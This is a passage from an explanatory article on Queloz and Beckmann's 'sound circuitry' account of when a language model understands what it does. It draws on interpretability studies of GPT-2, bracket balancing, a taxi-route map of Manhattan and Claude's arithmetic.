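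They define a model as understanding what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning mechanisms that reflect the structure of the subject well enough to give correct answers over a stated range of cases. The network has to contain these mechanisms, the case has to activate them in the right way, and they have to control the output. They don't have to be the same mechanisms every time. One team searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small part of the network that could do a task alone, and found several such parts with little overlap.

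The definition distinguishes between failures that look the same in a model's output. One network contained a mechanism that correctly distinguished logically valid arguments from invalid ones, but it could be overridden by other mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements sounded. In another study, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to almost 100%. The full model's failure to report the extra leg that its image encoder captured could be a similar case, though nobody has shown this.

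They also reinterpret the taxi routes that seemed to imply an incoherent map of Manhattan. In forthcoming work with André Freitas, they recovered an accurate map from the network's internal states. On long trips and forced detours, the network represented the taxi's position too weakly, and noise could make it continue from the wrong intersection. If this holds up, the network had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of where the taxi was, which would weaken the case that it never learned the city's layout.

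Their account also gives a reason not to dismiss a model because part of its method is crude. Claude's estimate of "around 92" is too imprecise to give the sum by itself, but combining it with the last digit gives the right answer. One good mechanism also doesn't prove that the model will be reliable elsewhere, since other cases may not activate it.

The main weakness of the account is that few people can apply it. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that nobody can fully reverse-engineer the largest ones. Defenders of a model might also explain away every failure by supposing that another mechanism overrode a sound one. Under the account, they need evidence from inside the network to claim this, but that evidence is often unavailable.

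Where researchers can't inspect a model's mechanisms, Queloz and Beckmann recommend testing it on unfamiliar cases to check that its answers change with relevant details but not with irrelevant ones. Someone who considers the model purely correlational would run the same tests, but would disagree with them about what to do after a failure. A model that has learned only a shortcut needs different training data, but if it has a sound mechanism that other mechanisms override, some further training or more room to reason before answering might be enough.
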